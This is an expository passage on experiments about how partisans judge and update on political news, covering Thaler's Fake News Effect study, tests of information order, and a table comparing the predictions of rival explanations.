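One way round the problem is to give people news from which a Bayesian would learn nothing, as Thaler (2020) did with 987 Americans in *The Fake News Effect*. Participants first answered numerical questions on topics such as crime, immigration and climate change, choosing a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants judged how likely it was to have come from True News.

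A participant who considers "higher" and "lower" equally likely has no reason to trust one message more than the other. Yet participants rated messages favouring their party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages against it. The gap appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among strong partisans. Trust in messages about neutral topics fell in between. A replication a year later found the same result.

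Participants also trusted Fake News about politics 6 points more than True News. Their guesses tended to be wrong in the direction that suited their politics, and Fake News messages always pointed further in that direction. Half of the participants could revise their guesses. They were somewhat more likely to follow messages that moved them away from the average guess than messages that moved them closer to it, so even uninformative news can push beliefs apart.

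Prior differences in trust can't explain these results, because participants didn't know which source had sent a message. Thaler did not measure discomfort, so dissonance is only one possible reason for the bias. If dissonance was the reason, people relieved it largely by deciding that unwelcome messages were false. Once Thaler controlled for trust in the messages, whether a message suited a person's party no longer had a clear effect on their revised guess. Rejecting messages fits poorly with the third step of the claim about news, in which people change their attitudes instead.

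Another design compares real information with hypothetical information. Little and Nunnari report that Lilley and Wheaton (2024) found that people changed their beliefs less when they received information as fact than when they considered it as a hypothetical, particularly if it was unfavourable. People have less reason to resist hypothetical information, but they may also overestimate how open-minded they would be if the information were real, which would produce the same gap.

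### Does the order of information matter?

Thaler's messages are unlike ordinary news, so Little and Nunnari looked for a test that works with realistic information. Their test uses the fact that a Bayesian should reach the same conclusion whichever of two pieces of information comes first, while someone motivated to agree with their party should not. People who first learn that their party supports a proposition can dismiss the arguments against it as they read them, but people who read the arguments first don't yet know which ones to resist.

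In the ballot study, half the endorsements came before the reasons and half came after. The order made no detectable difference, and the results rule out the endorsements having an effect even one percentage point larger when they came first. The 12-point effect of the party endorsements therefore looks like people using them as a shortcut rather than defending their party. However, the propositions were not strongly partisan. On an issue such as abortion, people already know where the parties stand, so researchers can't vary when people learn it.

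In a second study, another 1,500 people each wrote an argument for or against three of the propositions, with the side assigned at random. They learned their side either before or after reading some information. Among those who learned it after reading, writing in favour instead of against raised support by about 7 percentage points. This resembles the self-persuasion that could explain the results of the essay experiment in 39 laboratories. Among those who knew their side before reading, the difference was almost 12 points. About half of the extra effect appeared while they were reading, before they wrote anything.

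Little and Nunnari conclude that preparing to argue biases people more than partisanship alone does. If so, news should affect activists and people who regularly argue about politics more than viewers who don't. In most experiments on news, including the simulated primary and the month of watching CNN, researchers did not ask participants to argue with anyone.

### What each explanation predicts

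One experiment could test several of the explanations. Researchers would measure people's trust in a source and their attitudes to an unfamiliar politician and an unfamiliar vaccine. One group would then read many new reports of the politician attacking the vaccine, another would read the same report repeatedly, and a third would read an even mixture of attacks and endorsements. Asking only half of each group about discomfort would show whether the questions changed people's answers. The table gives each explanation's predictions in their simplest form.

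| Explanation | Felt discomfort | Effect of source trust | Effect of repetition | Effect of balanced news | Spread to linked attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance (two-belief model) | Follows the clash and comes before the change | None, by assumption | Moderates people whose attitudes clash with the news, then drives everyone to the extremes | Moderates at first; may polarise slowly if strong attitudes freeze | Both things named in the report change |
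| Rational updating with different trust | Not needed | Decides how far people move, and sometimes in which direction | Small after a few reports; stops at a limit set by prior beliefs and trust | Cancels out within one source; can polarise if each side trusts a different source | Only where the report is evidence, including trust in the source |
| Credibility judgements | Not needed | Decides whether a report has any effect | Small unless reports add new reasons | Each side accepts the half it finds credible | None expected, apart from the source's reputation |
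| Party cues and identity | Not needed for cues; likely if the group is under attack | The party behind a message matters most | Small once the party's position is clear | Small unless it reveals where the parties stand | To other issues on which the party takes a side |
| Group discussion | Possible when someone stands out from friends | Friends' views matter more than the outlet | Small unless talk brings new arguments or reveals others' positions | Reduces polarisation by widening the pool of arguments | Only to topics the group discusses |
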